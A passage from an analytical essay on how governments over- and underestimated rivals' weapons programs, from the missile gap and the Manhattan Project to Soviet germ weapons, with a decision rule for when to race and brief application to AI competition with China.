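Wohlstetter also finds underestimates during the missile gap. Americans forecast too few of the shorter-range Soviet missiles that threatened Europe, and by 1963 this error was about as large as the overestimate of ICBMs. The agencies' September 1961 count of the existing shorter-range force had been fairly good, so the mistake was in the forecasts. Americans had also expected the first Soviet ICBM test to come later than it did. They learned of this error in secret in 1957, before Sputnik, and Wohlstetter believes the high forecasts after Sputnik were partly a reaction to it.

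None of this shows that the underestimates of the 1960s did great harm. The United States already had about 1,000 Minutemen in service or on order, and the Soviets did not attack when they overtook it in numbers. Wohlstetter himself denies that either kind of error leads automatically to more or less spending. In the second part of his study, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), he points out that McNamara decided against a large missile defense for American cities because he expected the Soviets to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. But in the early 1950s, the United States spent heavily on air defenses partly because planners underestimated the Soviets and assumed that ICBMs would not arrive before the late 1960s.

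Wohlstetter hoped that Americans would not swing to the opposite extreme, but they did. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do in the 1970s. Many Americans feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most US missiles in their silos. According to the study, this fear was largely responsible for the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

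### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project is a harder case, because the fear behind it was reasonable when it began. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and the Allies knew little about what they had done since. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists were as good as his colleagues. He was also asking for a faster American program.

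According to Belfield, Hitler decided against an atomic program that same month. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist on the project, could not rule out that a nuclear reaction would ignite the atmosphere. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* gives a less precise date, the end of 1942, for the German judgement that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. Research continued on a small scale.

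The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not a serious threat, and it told the Americans. In January 1944 Groves replied that a German bomb seemed unlikely, but that he could not accept this as final while any real doubt remained. That November an American mission following the Allied armies through Europe found documents and laboratories showing that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

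Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, is the only scientist known to have left because there was no German bomb to deter. He had doubted for some time that he should be there, and in the biographical essay *Joseph Rotblat* he recalls staying only because the Germans might find a shortcut to a bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

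Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, says the most common reason other scientists gave for staying at Los Alamos was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others feared for their careers. Pablo, a commenter on Belfield's essay, stresses that the other scientists had the same information as Rotblat. But Rotblat couldn't try to persuade them, because security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. They had a file accusing him of spying, which he says he easily showed to be false. He agreed to say that he was leaving out of concern for his wife in Poland. Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, says officials also threatened Rotblat with deportation, but Rotblat's account doesn't mention this.

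The decisions to start and to continue the American bomb project should be judged separately. From 1939 to 1941 Germany had not yet rejected a bomb, so better intelligence could have shown only that its program was small. The scientists who pressed Roosevelt to start a project had sound reasons, as Belfield accepts. Their fear is better described as an overestimate from mid-1942, when the United States was just moving from research to production. By late 1944 fear of Germany could no longer justify continuing, although people could still argue for the bomb because of Japan or the Soviet Union.

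American haste also helped to create the next rival. Belfield says that spying on the Manhattan Project let the Soviets catch up in four years. If he is right, the United States sped up the Soviet program that the CIA then underestimated. This doesn't settle whether the project was a mistake, but judging it only by whether Germany built a bomb would overlook this harm.

### How likely does the threat have to be?

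Someone who doesn't know how close a rival is can still make a sensible decision by comparing the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the rival is close. Let L be the net loss from not hurrying if it is close, and r the harm from hurrying if it is not. Waiting has an expected cost of pL, and hurrying has an expected cost of (1 − p)r. Hurrying is better when

p > r/(r + L).

If L is ten times r, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. At that threshold, a person in 1941 who saw a 20% chance of a German bomb should have supported the American project, even though the threat would probably turn out to be false. If r equals L, the threshold rises to 50%, and the same person should have opposed the project.

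L is a net loss because a rushed program can have an accident even when the rival is close. Suppose being beaten would do 100 units of harm, an accident would do 500, and hurrying would certainly prevent being beaten. If rushing adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an accident, it adds 10 units of expected harm whether or not the rival is close. So r is 10, L is 100 − 10 = 90, and the threshold is 10%. If rushing adds 10 points, r and L are both 50 and the threshold is 50%. At 20 points or more, hurrying is never worthwhile.

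The accident risk therefore both raises r and lowers L. Hurrying may also fail to prevent defeat. If it succeeds only half the time in the example with a 2-point risk, L falls to 40 and the threshold doubles to 20%.

This explains why sensible people with the same evidence about a rival can disagree about which mistake is worse. American analysts of Soviet forces often leaned towards a plausible worst case. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that they thought an underestimate could bring disaster and an overestimate only "over insurance". They were treating r as the price of some unneeded weapons, which made it so small that almost any threat was worth preparing for.

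But according to the same CIA volume, analysts rarely considered that Soviet programs might partly be reactions to American ones. If hurrying makes the rival hurry too, r includes the danger from the rival's extra weapons as well as the money wasted. For a technology that could cause a global accident, r could equal or exceed L. The simple race model also supports this, since both kinds of error raised the risk of disaster in it.

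Many disputes about AI and China are probably also about which mistake would do more harm. People who favor pacing could accept David Sacks's estimate of the American lead and still reject his case against regulation. They mainly disagree with him about how much harm a rushed AI system might do, or how much it would matter if China caught up.

A government can gather more information before it chooses. Suppose p is 20% and L is 10. Under the rule, the government should hurry if r is 1, with an expected loss of 0.8, and wait if r is 10, with an expected loss of 2. Perfect intelligence would remove these losses, so in this example it is worth more when accidents are more harmful. Belfield's main advice, to make sure there is a race before joining one, fits this. But good intelligence can take years to arrive, as it did with the missile gap, and the government has to rely on the rule in the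 meantime.

### Belfield's critics

In the comments on Belfield's essay, one reader objected that both of his main cases support his view, while he mentions underestimates, such as that of the Soviet bomb effort, only in passing and leaves them out of his conclusions. Belfield agreed that the essay, which he meant as a cautionary tale, would be "quite clearly" inadequate as evidence of an overall pattern. He expects overestimates to be more common, because governments are fearful and arms makers profit from fear, but calls this an open question.

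That is a fair answer, but it limits what anyone can conclude about AI. A laboratory can't infer from two mistaken sprints how likely its own sprint is to be mistaken. A reader who remembered only the Soviet bomb would draw the opposite lesson with about as much justification.

Another reader thought Belfield was relying on hindsight. The reader argued that the atomic scientists had to consider what would happen if their worst fears were true, and that the prospect of a murderous regime getting the first atomic bomb was bad enough to justify the project. Belfield replied that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible, but that accurate information would still have been valuable. His reply is consistent with the decision rule, since a choice can be reasonable given what is known at the time even if checking first would have shown that it was better avoided.

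A third reader asked how anyone could have argued for delay in the middle of a total war. Belfield answered that not sprinting for a bomb was the normal choice. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all considered building one and decided it would cost too much and probably come too late. Even the United States did little until late 1941, after British scientists had pressed it to act.

This is Belfield's best reply, because it shows that the project was not inevitable. It is weaker evidence about whether the Americans chose well, because they had far more money and industry to spare than the other countries, so the same project took a smaller share of their resources. Belfield also suggests, though he admits this is speculation, that without the wartime sprint the bomb might have arrived about ten years later, perhaps after Stalin's death, when international control would have been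 easier. But the Soviets might have built a bomb first in those ten years, and American intelligence on their program was poor.

### Soviet fears about germ weapons

The Soviet Union could overestimate the United States too. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it then destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. The Soviets then broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons program in history.

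This case matters for the decision rule because the Americans told the truth publicly and it did not help. A rival that expects cheating can treat an honest announcement as part of the deception. Being wrong also risked much greater harm than wasted money, since a disease can spread to the country that made it.

It is unclear how much the false belief contributed. Belfield says only that the Soviets acted on it "at least in part", and he cites no Soviet document. He also told Pablo that a large military and industrial lobby had a stake in the Soviet program's growth. That lobby could have kept the program going whatever Soviet leaders believed about the Americans, much as contractors and generals supported American missiles after 1961.

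### What a fair count would need

Five of the cases described so far are overestimates: the German bomb, Soviet bombers, the first Soviet ICBMs, the Soviet ICBMs of the 1970s and American germ weapons. Two are underestimates: the first Soviet bomb and the missile build-up of the 1960s. But counting individual forecasts instead of programs would reverse the result, because Wohlstetter's study alone contains 49 forecasts with midpoints that were too low.

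Underestimates also seem common in nuclear intelligence. A researcher writing for Good Authority finds that underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, with Iraq in 2003 as a major exception. *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes the American record as uneven, with errors in both directions. The choice of question matters because an agency could underestimate the progress of every country that is building a bomb and still overestimate how many countries will try.

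A single case can't show whether an estimate was unreasonable. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, gives the example of a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. The only way to tell is to check, across many such predictions, whether generals win about 70% of the time.

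A fair sample would therefore start with every dated forecast of a rival's weapons in a set of archives, chosen before anyone checks which forecasts were wrong. It would have to include accurate forecasts, which get little attention because inquiries and journalists concentrate on failures. It would also need forecasts by several countries about several rivals. Researchers would separately score forecasts of what a rival had, what it could build and what it meant to build, and would not count repeated forecasts of the same program as independent cases.

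Even this would only show how often each error happens. To show which is worse, researchers would also have to record what each government did because of its estimate and what followed, including accidents and near misses in rushed programs. That would be the hardest part, because governments often keep such accidents secret and seldom write down what they would have done with a different estimate. The most serious AI accident that people fear has never happened, so researchers cannot get a value for r from any historical sample.
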